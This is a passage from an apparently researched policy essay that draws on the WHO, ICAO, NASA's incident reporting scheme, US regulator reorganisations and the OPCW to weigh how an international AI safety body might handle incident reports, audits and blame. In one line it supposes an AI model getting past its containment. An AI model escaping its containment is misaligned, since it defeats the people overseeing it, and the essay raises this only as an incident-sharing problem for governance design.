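In April 2020 Australia's prime minister, Scott Morrison, called for an independent inquiry into the pandemic and suggested that the WHO needed powers like those of weapons inspectors to enter countries. China's ambassador responded by questioning whether Chinese consumers would keep buying Australian wine and beef. In May China imposed heavy duties on Australian barley. It said the duties were a response to unfair pricing, which it had been investigating since 2018, but the timing convinced many Australians that China was punishing them. If so, China retaliated against the country that had proposed the new powers but did not reduce its own cooperation with the WHO.

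The proposal for inspectors got little support. That May, the World Health Assembly instead passed a resolution, with China's support, asking the WHO to help identify the source of the virus. China and the WHO agreed the terms of a joint study, and a team of international and Chinese experts worked in Wuhan in early 2021. The team did not physically inspect biosafety at the city's laboratories. Representatives of the Wuhan Institute of Virology, which studied bat coronaviruses, assured the team that staff had followed proper procedures.

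The team called a laboratory origin "extremely unlikely". Fortune (2021) reported that the WHO's Director-General, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, said he did not believe the assessment was "extensive enough" and asked for better data sharing in future. The United States, Japan, Britain and ten other countries also criticised the study. In July Tedros proposed a second phase that included audits of laboratories in Wuhan, but China rejected the plan.

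The WHO then set up a group of 27 scientists, the Scientific Advisory Group for the Origins of Novel Pathogens, to assess the evidence. It met 52 times and published its conclusions in the WHO's *Independent assessment of the origins of SARS-CoV-2* (2025). The table below lists the main requests governments had not met by then.

| Government | What the WHO asked for | What happened |
|---|---|---|
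| China | More than 500 genetic sequences from early patients | Not shared |
| China | Details of the animals sold at Wuhan's markets and where they came from | Not shared |
| China | Staff health records, audits and biosafety documents from Wuhan laboratories | Refused; China proposed investigating laboratories in other countries instead |
| United States | The data behind its agencies' reports on the virus's origin | No access |
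| Germany | The data behind a government report | Germany replied that it was still preparing the report |

The group found that the weight of the available evidence favoured a natural origin, with the virus passing to people from bats or through another animal. It could not rule out a laboratory accident because it had not received the information needed to assess one. In *COVID’s origins*, a 2026 comment in *Nature*, 23 of the group's original members repeated that there could be no certainty without more data.

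China's refusals fit the idea that governments withhold safety information when it might incriminate them. They do not show that China was hiding a laboratory accident, because it also withheld details about market animals, which bear on the natural explanation. Either origin could embarrass the authorities, who were responsible for both the laboratories and the wildlife trade. China did share other information. Chinese scientists had published the first full genome by 11 January 2020, which let other countries develop tests. As the joint team had recommended, they later tested 43,850 stored samples from Wuhan blood donors, and they found no antibodies to the virus. But genetic data from swabs taken at the market in January 2020 became available only in 2023.

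The United States pressed China for openness, then kept its own evidence from the scientists, presumably to protect its intelligence sources. An international AI body should expect governments that accuse others of breaches to withhold evidence too, whether or not it handles both inspections and safety engineering.

It is much harder to say whether the call for inspectors made China less cooperative, because China was already slow to share data before Morrison spoke. The Associated Press later obtained recordings of internal meetings from January 2020 in which WHO officials complained that China was not giving them enough information, even as the organisation praised China in public. The officials had reason to fear that they would lose what access they had if they criticised China. Although the WHO had no violations to punish, its public praise was very close to softened enforcement.

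The advisory group's independence did not keep politics out either. Three of its members, from institutions in China, Russia and Cambodia, asked the WHO not to list them as authors. Another resigned two weeks before publication, and a Cuban member objected to evaluating the possibility of a laboratory incident at all. Members served in a personal capacity, as those on the UN's AI panel do, but it was still harder for some than for others to sign a finding that might embarrass a government.

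Supporters of separate bodies could argue that the WHO should have concentrated on treating patients and left the UN to investigate who was to blame. This would have worked for some questions, such as whether a laboratory broke its own rules. But health officials also need to know where a virus came from to prevent the next pandemic, and China could have refused the UN just as easily. Similarly, AI engineers cannot fix a containment failure without learning how it happened.

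### The CIA's vaccination drive in Pakistan

The damage in Pakistan started when the CIA hired a Pakistani doctor, Shakil Afridi, to run a sham hepatitis B vaccination drive in Abbottabad, hoping to collect DNA from children in bin Laden's suspected compound. Neither the health workers Afridi recruited nor Pakistan's health authorities knew the purpose. It is still unclear whether the team obtained any DNA. *The Guardian* revealed the operation in July 2011, and the Pakistani Taliban cited it as proof that vaccinators were spies.

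Martinez-Bravo and Stegmann compared cohorts of children by date of birth. Most Pakistani children who receive the polio vaccine get their first dose within about three months of birth, so parents of children born well before July 2011 had usually decided whether to vaccinate before the news came out, while parents of children born afterwards had not. The researchers also expected the Taliban's message to be more persuasive in districts where Islamist parties had done well in the 2008 election. If the revelation mattered, vaccination should have fallen most among younger children in those districts.

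The share of children with a first polio dose fell by 5.8 percentage points, from an average of 42%, for each additional standard deviation of support for Islamist parties. The shares for measles and for the combined diphtheria, whooping cough and tetanus vaccine each fell by 5.4 points. The published version reports larger declines because it compares districts near the top of the range of Islamist support with districts near the bottom. The Taliban often spread rumours that the vaccine would sterilise girls, and the fall was greater among girls than boys. Polio cases also rose in districts with more Islamist support.

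Several checks make the result more credible. Vaccination had followed similar trends in the two kinds of district before the news. Records of polio campaigns showed no matching change in the number or size of vaccination drives, so the most likely explanation is that more parents refused. Parents in the affected districts also became less likely to consult a formally trained medical worker when a child was ill.

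The study leaves out the tribal areas on the Afghan border, where the Taliban were strongest, and counts only vaccinations that interviewers could confirm on a card. Because it compares districts, it would also miss any loss of trust that was equal across the country. Vaccination fell more where more people ignored or distrusted the mainstream media, which suggests that the Taliban's campaign caused much of the decline. The effect faded among children born after mid-2012, possibly because vaccinators had begun to enlist religious leaders to vouch for the vaccines.

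A state did the spying and the WHO took no part, so the case can't show that combining a health agency with an inspectorate would do similar damage. It also can't show how much separation helps, because there was no combined agency to compare with. Pakistan's government kept running vaccination drives with international support. But in 2012 it ordered foreign staff of the charity Save the Children to leave, after Afridi reportedly linked the charity to the CIA, which the charity denied. The expulsion is what we would expect if governments keep visitors out after a spying scandal.

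After the deans of twelve American schools of public health protested, the White House announced that the CIA would no longer use vaccination programmes as cover. This promise was the most useful remedy, and it had little to do with how health agencies were organised. Governments that set up an AI safety programme would need to promise not to use its visiting engineers as cover for spying, even if the programme had no connection with inspectors.

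### What the Pandemic Agreement leaves out

After COVID-19, governments mostly declined to give the WHO stronger powers. They amended the International Health Regulations in 2024, and the new text has applied since September 2025, according to the WHO. The amendments create a committee to help countries carry out the Regulations (WHO, 2024). The committee must work in a "non-adversarial, non-punitive" way, so it can discuss a government's failure to report but cannot punish the government for it.

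The World Health Assembly adopted a separate Pandemic Agreement on 20 May 2025. The WHO describes it as legally binding, but it does not provide for inspectors to enter a country or for sanctions on a government that hides an outbreak. It also states that the WHO gains no authority to order measures such as lockdowns or travel bans. Governments may have left out these powers more to protect their sovereignty than to preserve the WHO's good relations with health ministries, though either motive would explain the choice. The United States stopped taking part in the talks in January 2025, when President Trump ordered its withdrawal from the WHO. One reason he gave was that the WHO had failed to show independence from its members' political influence, so an agency can evidently face doubts about its impartiality even if it has no inspectors.

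The Agreement cannot open for signature until members finish an annex on sharing pathogens and the benefits that come from them. The annex would extend the bargain that ended Indonesia's dispute. Countries would quickly share samples and genetic data. In a pandemic, participating manufacturers would aim to give the WHO access to 20% of their production of the relevant vaccines, treatments and tests, at least half of that as a donation. The enforceable duties would fall on companies, through contracts with the WHO.

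Members have struggled to agree even on that. On 22 May 2026 the Assembly gave negotiators another year (Buder, 2026, *PABS Annex to the WHO Pandemic Agreement*). In July the African countries and the European Union put forward rival designs. Both included binding contracts but differed on where to keep samples and data, and on when a company would start to owe something in return. Members also disagreed about whether the annex should contain complete contracts or only minimum terms for the WHO to build on. A September round brought positions closer but produced no consensus (Ramakrishnan, 2026, *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations*). In November members reaffirmed that they aim to finish in time for the May 2027 Assembly (WHO, 2026, *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex*).

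*WHO PABS Annex Negotiations* (Love, 2026) argues that the negotiators are trying to enforce the bargain at the wrong point. In Love's view, access to samples gives countries little leverage over companies, which can often get the same pathogen elsewhere, and making access to information conditional slows research. It may also be impractical to prove which company used which sequence. Love would instead have governments enforce benefit sharing when products are authorised and sold, since manufacturers cannot avoid that step.

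The same reasoning could help an AI agreement. Governments could require developers to accept safety duties before selling their models, without tying sales to incident reports. Companies would then have less reason to fear reporting, though the requirement would not cover models that developers or governments use only in-house.

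## How does ICAO keep accident prevention apart from blame and security?

After a plane crash, as after a disease outbreak, somebody usually has a reason to keep quiet. Pilots may lose their licences, an airline may face lawsuits, and a government may have to admit that its inspectors missed a fault. Investigators still learn a great deal from crashes, and airlines in other countries change their procedures in response. ICAO writes the international rules for these investigations. It also writes rules against hijacking and sabotage, and its Council, a board of 40 member states, occasionally decides that a government has broken the Chicago Convention. Because one organisation under one Secretary General does all of this, ICAO relies heavily on rules about who may see each kind of information and how they may use it.

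### Investigating accidents without assigning blame

ICAO's technical standards are in annexes to the Convention, and Annex 13 covers accident investigation. According to the summary of the current edition in ICAO's *Annex 13* (2024), the sole objective of an investigation is prevention, not apportioning blame or liability.

ICAO does not normally investigate accidents. The country where the aircraft crashed leads the investigation, and the countries that registered, operated, designed or built the aircraft can send representatives. A country with many citizens among the victims may also appoint an expert, as Uniting Aviation's *What are the accident investigation provisions in Annex 13* explains. That expert can visit the scene, see the facts that the lead country releases and receive the final report. With so many foreigners involved, a government would struggle to hide a fault, but it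 can accept the findings without admitting guilt.

Someone may still deserve punishment for an accident, but ICAO's *Manual of Aircraft Accident and Incident Investigation* (2015) requires any proceedings on blame or liability to be separate from the safety investigation. Police and prosecutors therefore have to gather their own evidence. Standard 5.12 of Annex 13, which SKYbrary's *ICAO Laws and Regulations* (2022) lists under "Non-disclosure of records", limits their access to the safety investigators' material, such as witness statements and cockpit voice recordings. The country leading the investigation may release this material for another purpose only if a competent authority decides that the benefit outweighs the likely harm to this investigation and future ones.

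Annex 19, on safety management, protects information that people volunteer when there has been no accident. States must not use data from voluntary reporting schemes to discipline, sue or prosecute the employees concerned. Exceptions cover gross negligence, wilful misconduct and crime, and cases where an authority decides that justice requires disclosure and that this need outweighs the damage to safety. The annex recommends, but does not require, the same protection for reports that the law compels people to make.

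These protections depend on the strength of each country's laws. In March 2015, two days after a Germanwings co-pilot deliberately flew an airliner into the French Alps, a French prosecutor told reporters what the voice recorder had captured, although the safety investigators had barely started work. ICAO can audit a country's laws, but it cannot stop a prosecutor from disclosing what is on a recording.

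Annex 13 also contains a transfer rule, which sets out when safety staff must pass information to enforcement authorities. If investigators come to suspect "unlawful interference", ICAO's term for hijacking, sabotage and similar acts, they must make sure the aviation security authorities know immediately. A pilot's honest mistake does not trigger the rule, and the rule does not require investigators to hand over everything witnesses have told them.

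### What aviation security means

Annex 17, which ICAO adopted in 1974 after a wave of hijackings, covers security. It requires governments to screen passengers and baggage, control access to the restricted parts of airports and check the backgrounds of staff. This is unrelated to nonproliferation, since ICAO's security auditors are not looking for governments that have secretly built something they promised not to build.

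A government and its ICAO auditors therefore usually both want hijackers to fail. A bad audit result may embarrass the government, but it does not expect the auditors to name it as the culprit. So ICAO's half-century of handling safety and security together is weak evidence that a combined AI agency could do the same. ICAO's security work is more like that of an AI body that helps developers protect their models from thieves, which most governments would welcome. ICAO comes closest to the security mission when its Council rules on whether a state has broken the Convention.

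### Two audit programmes

ICAO launched its safety audits in 1999 and made them mandatory for all members, according to SKYbrary's *ICAO Universal Safety Oversight Audit Programme (USOAP)*. Auditors examine how well a government supervises its aviation industry, including its laws, the training of its inspectors, and how it licenses pilots, approves airlines and oversees airports and air traffic control. They do not grade individual airlines. According to ICAO's *Safety Audit Results*, a serious finding means that the state is not supervising well enough, but not necessarily that a particular airline or airport is unsafe.

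In 2006 the heads of national aviation authorities agreed to make audit results public, despite strong reservations about how others might misread them, the Flight Safety Foundation (2007) reported. Releasing at least a summary became mandatory in March 2008, and by the middle of that year every member had consented, according to the Flight Safety Foundation (2008). Anyone can now look up a country's scores and compare them with the global average.

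The most serious result is a "significant safety concern", which means that a state lets an airline or another licence holder keep operating without meeting the minimum requirements, creating an immediate risk. If the state does not fix the problem quickly, ICAO puts a red flag against its name on a public website. Thailand received one in 2015. Its regulator had reportedly satisfied only 21 of 100 criteria and then failed to correct the shortcomings, according to Payload Asia's *ICAO officially issues an SSC against Thailand*. Japan and South Korea then restricted new flights by Thai airlines, and the United States lowered the country's safety rating. ICAO removed the flag in 2017, after Thailand had set up a new regulator and begun re-approving its international airlines from scratch.

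Security audits began in 2002, after the attacks of 11 September 2001. They cover much more than the aviation regulator. Over two weeks in November 2025, ICAO's team in Thailand examined the Immigration Bureau, the Customs Department and the consular service, as well as two airports and an air traffic control centre, according to The Nation's *ICAO audit shows strong improvement in Thailand’s aviation security standards* (2025).

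Far fewer people see the results. ICAO sends the government its report within 60 days of the final briefing, and only that government and ICAO staff who need the report may read it, according to ICAO training slides (2024). ICAO's *Limited Transparency* describes two charts that other member states get on a secure website. One shows how much of a security oversight system the country has in place, and the other how far it complies with Annex 17. ICAO has had a definition of a "significant security concern" since 2010. If a state leaves such a concern unresolved, ICAO alerts the other members but not the public.

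| | Safety audit | Security audit |
|---|---|---|
| What auditors examine | How well the state supervises airlines, pilots, airports and air traffic control | How well the state protects aviation from attack |
| Who sees the full report | Mainly the state and ICAO, though states may publish it | The state, and ICAO staff who need it |
| What other states see | Scores, and any unresolved serious concern | Two charts, and any unresolved serious concern |
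| What the public sees | The same scores and red flags | Nothing, unless the state chooses to talk |
| What follows a serious finding | A short deadline, then a public red flag; other states may restrict flights | A deadline, then a confidential alert to other states |

ICAO explains the difference by saying that published security gaps could help "bad actors" plan an attack. Most safety results carry little such risk. If a country trains its inspectors badly, for example, passengers, insurers and foreign regulators can all use that information, but a terrorist can do little with it. But secrecy prevents outsiders from checking whether ICAO goes easier on the security failings of influential members.

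An AI body would find it harder to sort its information this way. A description of how a model got past its containment would help engineers at other companies prevent a repeat, but it might also help someone release a model on purpose. Much of what the body learned would probably have to stay among governments and developers, as security audits do.

States accept public grades, despite how much the red flag hurt Thailand, partly because auditors do not rely on governments to admit their own failings. The auditors read laws, inspect files and interview officials, and a government that refused to let them in would alarm its neighbours anyway. An AI body could publish similar grades for national regulators without discouraging incident reports, as long as its auditors did not use those reports to set the grades.

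### Reporting to NASA instead of the regulator

Incident reports depend on people admitting mistakes, and the United States learned in the 1970s how much it matters who receives the reports. In December 1974, a TWA crew misunderstood an instruction and flew into a ridge near Washington, killing all 92 people on board. United Airlines had already told the regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), that similar wording was confusing some of its crews. The FAA replied that it did not know what to do with the information, according to *Secret is safe*, a history published by the pilots' association AOPA.

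The FAA opened its own reporting scheme on 30 April 1975. The scheme already offered a limited waiver of disciplinary action, according to *The Acquisition and Use of Incident Data* by William Reynard, who later directed the scheme's successor. But pilots would have been reporting their own mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences. They also believed that the FAA had manipulated or left out the data they supplied for an earlier study of near misses, according to Eisenbraun's *The Aviation Safety Reporting System* (1980). The airline pilots' union told the FAA that the agency could not be the one to receive the reports.

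From 15 April 1976 the reports went to NASA, which could not discipline anyone. FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (1976), the circular that announced the change, set out the terms:

- The reporter's name went on a detachable strip. NASA could use it to ask questions, then posted it back and kept no record of the name.
- The FAA waived disciplinary action against everyone involved in an incident, including those who had not reported it, if NASA had received a report in time. The usual deadline was five days.
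- The FAA had 45 days to ask NASA whether a report existed. If it didn't ask, the waiver applied.
- Accidents and crimes fell outside the scheme. NASA passed those reports to investigators or the Justice Department with the names still attached.
- In cases of recklessness, gross negligence or wilful misconduct, the FAA could not use the report but could still act on other evidence.

NASA received 1,464 reports in the first three months, according to *NASA Aviation Safety Reporting System Quarterly Report Number 76-1* (Billings, Lauber and colleagues, 1976). About 99% of the reporters gave their names, which suggests they trusted NASA to remove those names. The reports led to 130 alerts about possible hazards. By mid-August NASA had received replies to 108 of these alerts, and in 70 cases somebody had fixed the problem, was fixing it or had promised to.

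| Period | Who received reports | Protection from the FAA | Reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1968–71, near misses only | FAA | Immunity, withdrawn after about a year | Fell so far that the FAA gave up |
| 1975–76 | FAA | Limited waiver | Few; none in the first six months by one account |
| 1976–79 | NASA | Waiver for everyone involved | 1,464 in three months, later over 5,000 a year |
| Since 1979 | NASA | Narrower waiver, for the reporter only | About 32,000 a year by 1997; 94,302 in 2017 |

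The data on how many reports the FAA's own scheme received are poor. Eisenbraun cited testimony to Congress that reports rose about tenfold when NASA took over, which is hard to reconcile with AOPA's statement that the FAA had received none after six months. By either account, the FAA received very few reports.

The transfer probably caused much of the rise, because the FAA had already offered a waiver in 1975 and hardly anyone had used it. But in 1976 NASA also promised to remove names, and groups representing pilots and air traffic controllers agreed to recommend the scheme to their members after winning changes such as keeping airlines' names out of the database. The immunity may also have become more convincing. Linda Connell, another former director of the NASA scheme, told AOPA that the FAA's deputy administrator had insisted on making it "really strong". *The US Aviation Safety Reporting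 System* (1997) says the number of reports later grew from about 3,000 a year to 32,000. That growth must have had further causes, since NASA received the reports throughout.

The earlier near-miss scheme shows that immunity also matters. The FAA received the reports throughout, but reporting collapsed when it withdrew immunity. In the reporting rule, NASA's secrecy lowered p, the chance that a report would lead to a penalty, and the waiver lowered C, the size of the penalty.

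The waiver hindered enforcement, and in 1979 the FAA's head, Langhorne Bond, tried to abolish it. He complained that it had blocked 116 cases against airline pilots over two years, a period in which the agency completed 324. One airline had given its pilots blank forms and told them to file one whenever they might have broken a rule. Critics replied that Bond was exaggerating. John Burton, the congressman who oversaw the scheme, found that in about 28% of the blocked cases the FAA had failed to ask NASA in time.

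They compromised by limiting the waiver to the person who reported, and to inadvertent violations by someone with no earlier offence on record. The FAA could also record the violation without punishing it. The number of reports kept growing, despite some fears that a narrower waiver would ruin the scheme. Reynard thought a reporting scheme might succeed without a promise to overlook the incident, but that it needs a promise that nobody will use the report itself against the person who wrote it.

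An AI agency could copy the detachable strip, but it would probably hide the reporter's identity less well. Thousands of pilots might have missed the same altitude, but only a few companies train the most capable models, so an engineer at another company might well guess which one had written a report even without its name. The American scheme also protected individuals from a regulator in their own country. An international version would have to persuade governments to report, and they have more to lose and can stop reporting altogether.

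### When the Council judges a state

ICAO's Council is made up of government representatives and is not a court, but the Convention lets it investigate obstacles to air travel and settle disputes between members. It has recently used both powers for attribution, meaning an official finding of who is responsible for a prohibited act.

On 23 May 2021, Belarusian air traffic controllers told the crew of a Ryanair flight from Athens to Vilnius that there was a bomb on board. The aircraft diverted to Minsk, where police arrested Roman Protasevich, an opposition journalist, and his companion. There was no bomb. Because there had been no accident, the Council asked ICAO staff to establish the facts in an inquiry outside Annex 13. In their first report, in January 2022, the staff concluded that the threat was deliberately false but could not determine who was responsible, partly because Belarus had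 not supplied important recordings.

A Minsk controller who had handled the flight then gave evidence from abroad. The updated report blamed senior Belarusian officials, and in July 2022 the Council condemned Belarus for unlawful interference. Belarus remained an ICAO member. The European Union had already barred Belarusian airlines from its airspace in June 2021, so most of the punishment did not depend on ICAO. It would be hard to blame the Council for any later worsening of relations between Belarus and Western aviation officials.

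After a missile destroyed Malaysia Airlines flight MH17 over eastern Ukraine on 17 July 2014, killing all 298 people on board, different bodies dealt with prevention and blame. The Dutch Safety Board investigated under Annex 13 and reported in 2015 that the weapon was a Russian-made Buk. It recommended better ways to keep airliners out of war zones but did not say who had fired it. Police and prosecutors from several countries ran a separate criminal investigation, and in 2022 a Dutch court convicted three men in their absence.

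The Council acted last. In March 2022 Australia and the Netherlands brought a case against Russia over the downing of flight MH17, and in June 2024 Russia withdrew from the proceedings, saying that it did not recognise ICAO's jurisdiction, according to Meduza's *U.N. aviation authority rules Russia responsible for 2014 downing of Malaysia Airlines* (2025). On 12 May 2025 the Council found Russia responsible, according to the Government of the Netherlands' *ICAO Council* (2025). It decided that Russia had breached Article 3 bis of the Convention, which prohibits using weapons against civil aircraft in flight. The French Foreign Ministry's *ICAO Council vote on the downing of flight MH17* (2025) said that the Council had never gone so far in such a case.

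Keeping the investigations apart let the Dutch publish lessons for airlines ten years before ICAO's members ruled on Russia's guilt. Russia took part in the safety investigation, although it disputed the results. It might have refused if the same report were also meant to name a culprit.

### Russia after the MH17 decision

Russia appealed to the International Court of Justice. РИА Новости's *Россия будет добиваться отмены решения совета ИКАО по MH17* (2026) reported that in June 2026 the Russian foreign ministry said it would seek to have the decision annulled. ПРАЙМ's *Россия в суде ООН намерена вскрыть предвзятость расследователей по MH17* (2026) reported that by November Russia also hoped to use the case to show bias among the investigators and courts that had held it responsible. Under the Convention, the appeal suspends the Council's decision, so Russia has not had to pay yet. If Russia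 lost and still refused to comply, the heaviest penalty ICAO could impose would be to suspend its vote.

Russia has also lost its place on the Council, but the MH17 decision cannot have caused the first loss, which came nearly three years earlier. ICAO's members voted Russia off in 2022, seven months after it launched its full-scale invasion of Ukraine. They also objected that year to its treatment of hundreds of leased foreign aircraft. Western sanctions had ended the leases, but Russia kept the aircraft and put them on its own register while many were still on another country's. Russia failed again to win a seat in September 2025, four months after the MH17 decision, which may have lost it some votes.

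In 2026 an amendment to the Convention enlarged the Council from 36 members to 40, and ICAO held an election for the new seats on 20 November. Ethiopia and Türkiye won 133 votes each, Oman 125 and Indonesia 110, according to allAfrica's *Ethiopia Wins Seat On Expanded UN Aviation Council With 133 Votes* (2026). Russia did not stand, which Ukraine's foreign ministry presented as a success for its effort to isolate Moscow, according to UNN's *Россия после двух провалов даже не решилась баллотироваться в Совет ИКАО* (2026). The next election is due in 2028 (Thome, *Ethiopia, Indonesia, Oman and Türkiye elected to ICAO Council*, 2026).

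Russia's cooperation on safety has suffered less than its standing. That cooperation was already strained in 2022, when ICAO issued a significant safety concern over Russia's supervision of the re-registered aircraft. Sanctions cut off spare parts, and Russia and Western countries closed their airspace to each other's airlines. These problems came from the war and began before the Council ruled on MH17, so they don't show what effect the ruling had.

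Two later episodes are more useful. In December 2024 an Azerbaijan Airlines jet crashed in Kazakhstan after being hit over Russia. Russian specialists joined the Annex 13 investigation, although their government had withdrawn from the MH17 case six months earlier. In September 2026, well after the ruling, Russia sent ICAO's Secretary General an urgent appeal for the organisation to condemn Ukraine's warnings that Russian airspace was dangerous. Ukraine had asked ICAO to help stop all civil flights there, citing the growing number of its own drones over Russia, according to Vesti.az's *Россия срочно обратилась в ICAO из-за угроз гражданской авиации*. ICAO had earlier warned of rising risks in conflict zones without naming any country.

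Russia rejects the Council's right to judge it but still wants ICAO's help when a safety dispute affects its airlines. This is much better than a complete break, but it is weak evidence of candour. Russia loses nothing by appealing to ICAO against an enemy, and outsiders cannot tell whether its regulator has become less frank about its own failings.

### One organisation, with reports kept elsewhere

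ICAO's record best supports a single body with strict rules on how information is used. Its members have combined accident prevention, protection from attack and even judgments against states without seriously damaging their safety work. But ICAO itself collects very little of the information that people are most afraid to give. National investigators hold witness statements, and reporting schemes like NASA's hold people's accounts of their own mistakes. ICAO sets the standards for protecting both and audits whether governments meet them. It therefore combines the missions at the international level but keeps them separate where this sensitive information is collected and candour matters most.

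An AI agency could follow the same pattern by requiring every member to protect incident reports, checking that they did so and sharing the lessons, while an independent recipient in each country kept the original reports. It is harder to say whether a firewall inside the agency could protect the reports instead. The pattern works less well if the government has something to hide, since it might read the reports or pressure the recipient. Aviation addresses this by giving other countries a place in the investigation, but AI developers would resist that because foreign participants might learn their commercial secrets.

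The Council's judgments are a poor guide to what would happen if the agency had inspectors, who would look for breaches all the time. The judgments are rare and follow complaints by other governments, and in the MH17 case the complaining states supplied the evidence.

The transfer rule would also be harder to write for AI. Aviation investigators can usually tell a crash from an attack after examining the wreckage, and most crashes don't break a commitment between states. An AI accident can itself break one, so a rule requiring safety staff to pass on every sign of a breach would cover many of the incidents they most needed to hear about.

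## What happened where missions were split, or enforcement was added?

The IAEA and ICAO have each kept roughly the same mix of duties for decades, so we can only guess how separate bodies would have done. Organisations whose structure or duties changed are better evidence. After three disasters around 2010, governments reorganised regulators that had several jobs. In 2018, by contrast, the members of an international inspectorate gave it the new job of naming the culprits in chemical attacks.

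### Breaking up regulators

In April 2010 an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon, a drilling rig leased by BP, led to a spill of several million barrels of oil into the Gulf of Mexico. The Minerals Management Service, which regulated offshore drilling in the US, was also responsible for developing offshore oil and gas and for collecting the money that companies owed the government. Many critics blamed the spill on this combination. About a month after the explosion, the Interior Secretary said that the agency had "three distinct and conflicting missions" and that the department would divide them. Carrigan's *Structured to Fail?* (2012), a dissertation that became a book in 2017, describes how a new office was collecting the revenue by October 2010, and how a year later the department put safety regulation and energy development in separate bureaus.

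In March 2011, an earthquake and tsunami caused a meltdown at Japan's Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant. The country's Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency was responsible for both promoting and overseeing nuclear power. Critics saw this dual role as a reason for the agency's failure, and the government overhauled nuclear regulation.

The financial crisis led the US Congress to consider taking bank supervision away from the Federal Reserve, the central bank. Congress decided against that but moved consumer protection from the Federal Reserve and several other agencies to a new Consumer Financial Protection Bureau.

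These reforms separated regulation from promotion, revenue collection or other economic work, but they did not separate enforcement from cooperation on safety. The Bureau of Safety and Environmental Enforcement, one of the three bureaus that replaced the MMS, kept both jobs. All three stayed in the Interior Department under one Secretary, which makes them more like the IAEA's departments than separate bodies. The reforms are therefore more relevant to WAICO, if it ever acquired inspectors, than to an agency that combined inspectors with safety engineers.

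The reforms are also hard to judge by their results. Large blowouts and meltdowns are rare under any regulator, so a decade without one is only weak evidence that the reforms worked.

The MMS itself came out of an earlier reorganisation. Interior Secretary James Watt created it in 1982, mainly because the US Geological Survey had failed to balance collecting royalties with its scientific work, according to a review of Carrigan's book from the libertarian Cato Institute. Politicians, government auditors and *Time* magazine welcomed the change. The reform dealt with that conflict, but the new agency contained another, which people later blamed for the 2010 spill.

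### Do regulators with several purposes perform worse?

Carrigan tested the general belief behind such reforms. Between 2002 and 2008 the White House budget office rated US federal programmes, partly on whether they met their goals. Carrigan matched 1,062 programmes to 144 agencies and used the programmes' scores on meeting goals to give each agency an average out of 100.

| Type of agency | Number of agencies | Average score |
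|---|---|---|
| Only regulates | 11 | 63.3 |
| Does not regulate | 95 | 56.2 |
| Regulates and has other purposes | 38 | 47.9 |

Regulators with several purposes scored about 24% lower than those that only regulated. Only 11 agencies did nothing but regulate, so Carrigan's main test compared the 38 mixed agencies with all the others. The mixed agencies scored 9 points lower, a gap that would seldom arise by chance (p = 0.017). The gap was about the same after adjusting for agencies' funding and political leanings, and when Carrigan compared agencies within the same government department.

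One weakness of the ratings is that the White House was assessing its own government's agencies. Under President George W. Bush, agencies with a more conservative reputation scored higher. A difference in reputation about as large as that between the Department of Labor and the Department of the Interior was associated with an extra 11 points, more than the whole penalty for mixing purposes. Carrigan adjusted for reputation, but no adjustment can show that the ratings measured performance well.

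Carrigan found that mixed agencies scored about the same on their regulatory programmes (49.0) as on the rest (48.2). Nor did their scores rise or fall steadily with the share of their budget that went to regulation. If officials neglected the task that is harder to measure, as the economists argue, we might expect poor regulation and good results elsewhere. Instead, whatever was wrong in these agencies seems to have affected all of their work.

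One possible explanation is confusion about goals. In staff surveys, 29% of employees at mixed agencies strongly agreed that they knew how their work related to the agency's goals, only slightly less than the roughly 32% at other agencies.

*Unpacking the Effects of Competing Mandates on Agency Performance*, a later article by Carrigan (2018), suggests a more specific cause. It found that US agencies with more programmes performed worse, largely because they were more likely to have to take conflicting stances towards the same people. This is the domestic finding closest to the problem of a combined AI agency. Separate bodies would spare their own staff this conflict, but a developer would still have to deal with both and wonder what one told the other.

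Some combinations of missions seem to do less harm. Agencies that mixed research and development with other programmes scored about the same as the rest, although the estimate was too imprecise to rule out an effect of several points. If the result holds for international bodies, an inspectorate could sponsor safety research more easily than it could get organisations to report their own mistakes.

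### Why splitting may not help

Carrigan did not conclude that governments should break up every regulator with several purposes. The figures compare existing agencies, and those with several purposes may do badly because legislators give them harder jobs. If so, splitting one would leave two agencies with hard jobs.

Two jobs with conflicting goals may also depend on the same knowledge. At a congressional hearing in March 2010, the Federal Reserve's chairman, Ben Bernanke, and a former chairman, Paul Volcker, defended its role in supervising banks. Supporters of that role said that close contact with banks gave the Federal Reserve data for setting interest rates and helped it decide when to lend to a bank in trouble. Opponents replied that it might set monetary policy to protect the banks it supervised and hide its own mistakes. Bernanke and Volcker had an interest in the outcome, but they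 described a real benefit that a split could destroy. Carrigan thought that separating jobs within an agency could also lose some of the advantages of close contact, though it could make goals clearer.

A reorganised regulator also answers to the same politicians. In the 1990s Congress nearly abolished the MMS, then passed a law in 1995 that encouraged deepwater drilling, and the revenue the agency produced became its best protection. Congress and the oil industry were content with this arrangement until 2010. A separate safety bureau might have resisted their pressure a little better, but it would still have depended on Congress for its budget.

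The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau has a narrow mission and determined opponents. Some members of Congress tried to abolish it, and in 2017 Congress cancelled its rule on arbitration. The Cato Institute's reviewer, who was sympathetic to the bureau's critics, cited it as a warning that reorganisation guarantees nothing. The bureau's troubles also fit the idea that an agency is safer if its opponents want something from it.

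### How the chemical weapons inspectorate gained the power to blame

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) inspects its 193 member states, oversees the destruction of their chemical weapons and supports the peaceful use of chemistry. It combined these roles long before it could attribute attacks. Its founders modelled it on the IAEA, according to *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024).

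At first, a separate body was responsible for assigning blame. Chemical attacks in Syria continued after the 2013 investigation, which confirmed a sarin attack without naming a culprit, and in 2015 the UN Security Council set up a joint UN–OPCW mechanism to identify those responsible. It blamed Syrian forces for three attacks in 2014 and 2015 and for a sarin attack on Khan Shaykhun in April 2017. It also blamed Islamic State for other attacks. The mechanism's mandate then lapsed, and Russia, Syria's ally, vetoed attempts to restart independent investigations, according to the Arms Control Association's *OPCW Granted Mandate to Place Blame*. The OPCW's fact-finding mission could still establish that someone had used a chemical weapon, but it had no mandate to say who.

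Britain and 30 other countries proposed giving that task to the OPCW. Members approved the plan at a special session on 27 June 2018 by 82 votes to 24, with 26 abstentions, according to McLeish, in *Chemical weapons*. No country has a veto at the OPCW, and abstentions do not count towards the two-thirds majority. The decision, OPCW's *Addressing the Threat from Chemical Weapons Use* (2018), required the staff to identify the perpetrators of attacks in Syria. It also allowed the Director-General to provide experts to any member that asked for help identifying who was behind an attack on its territory.

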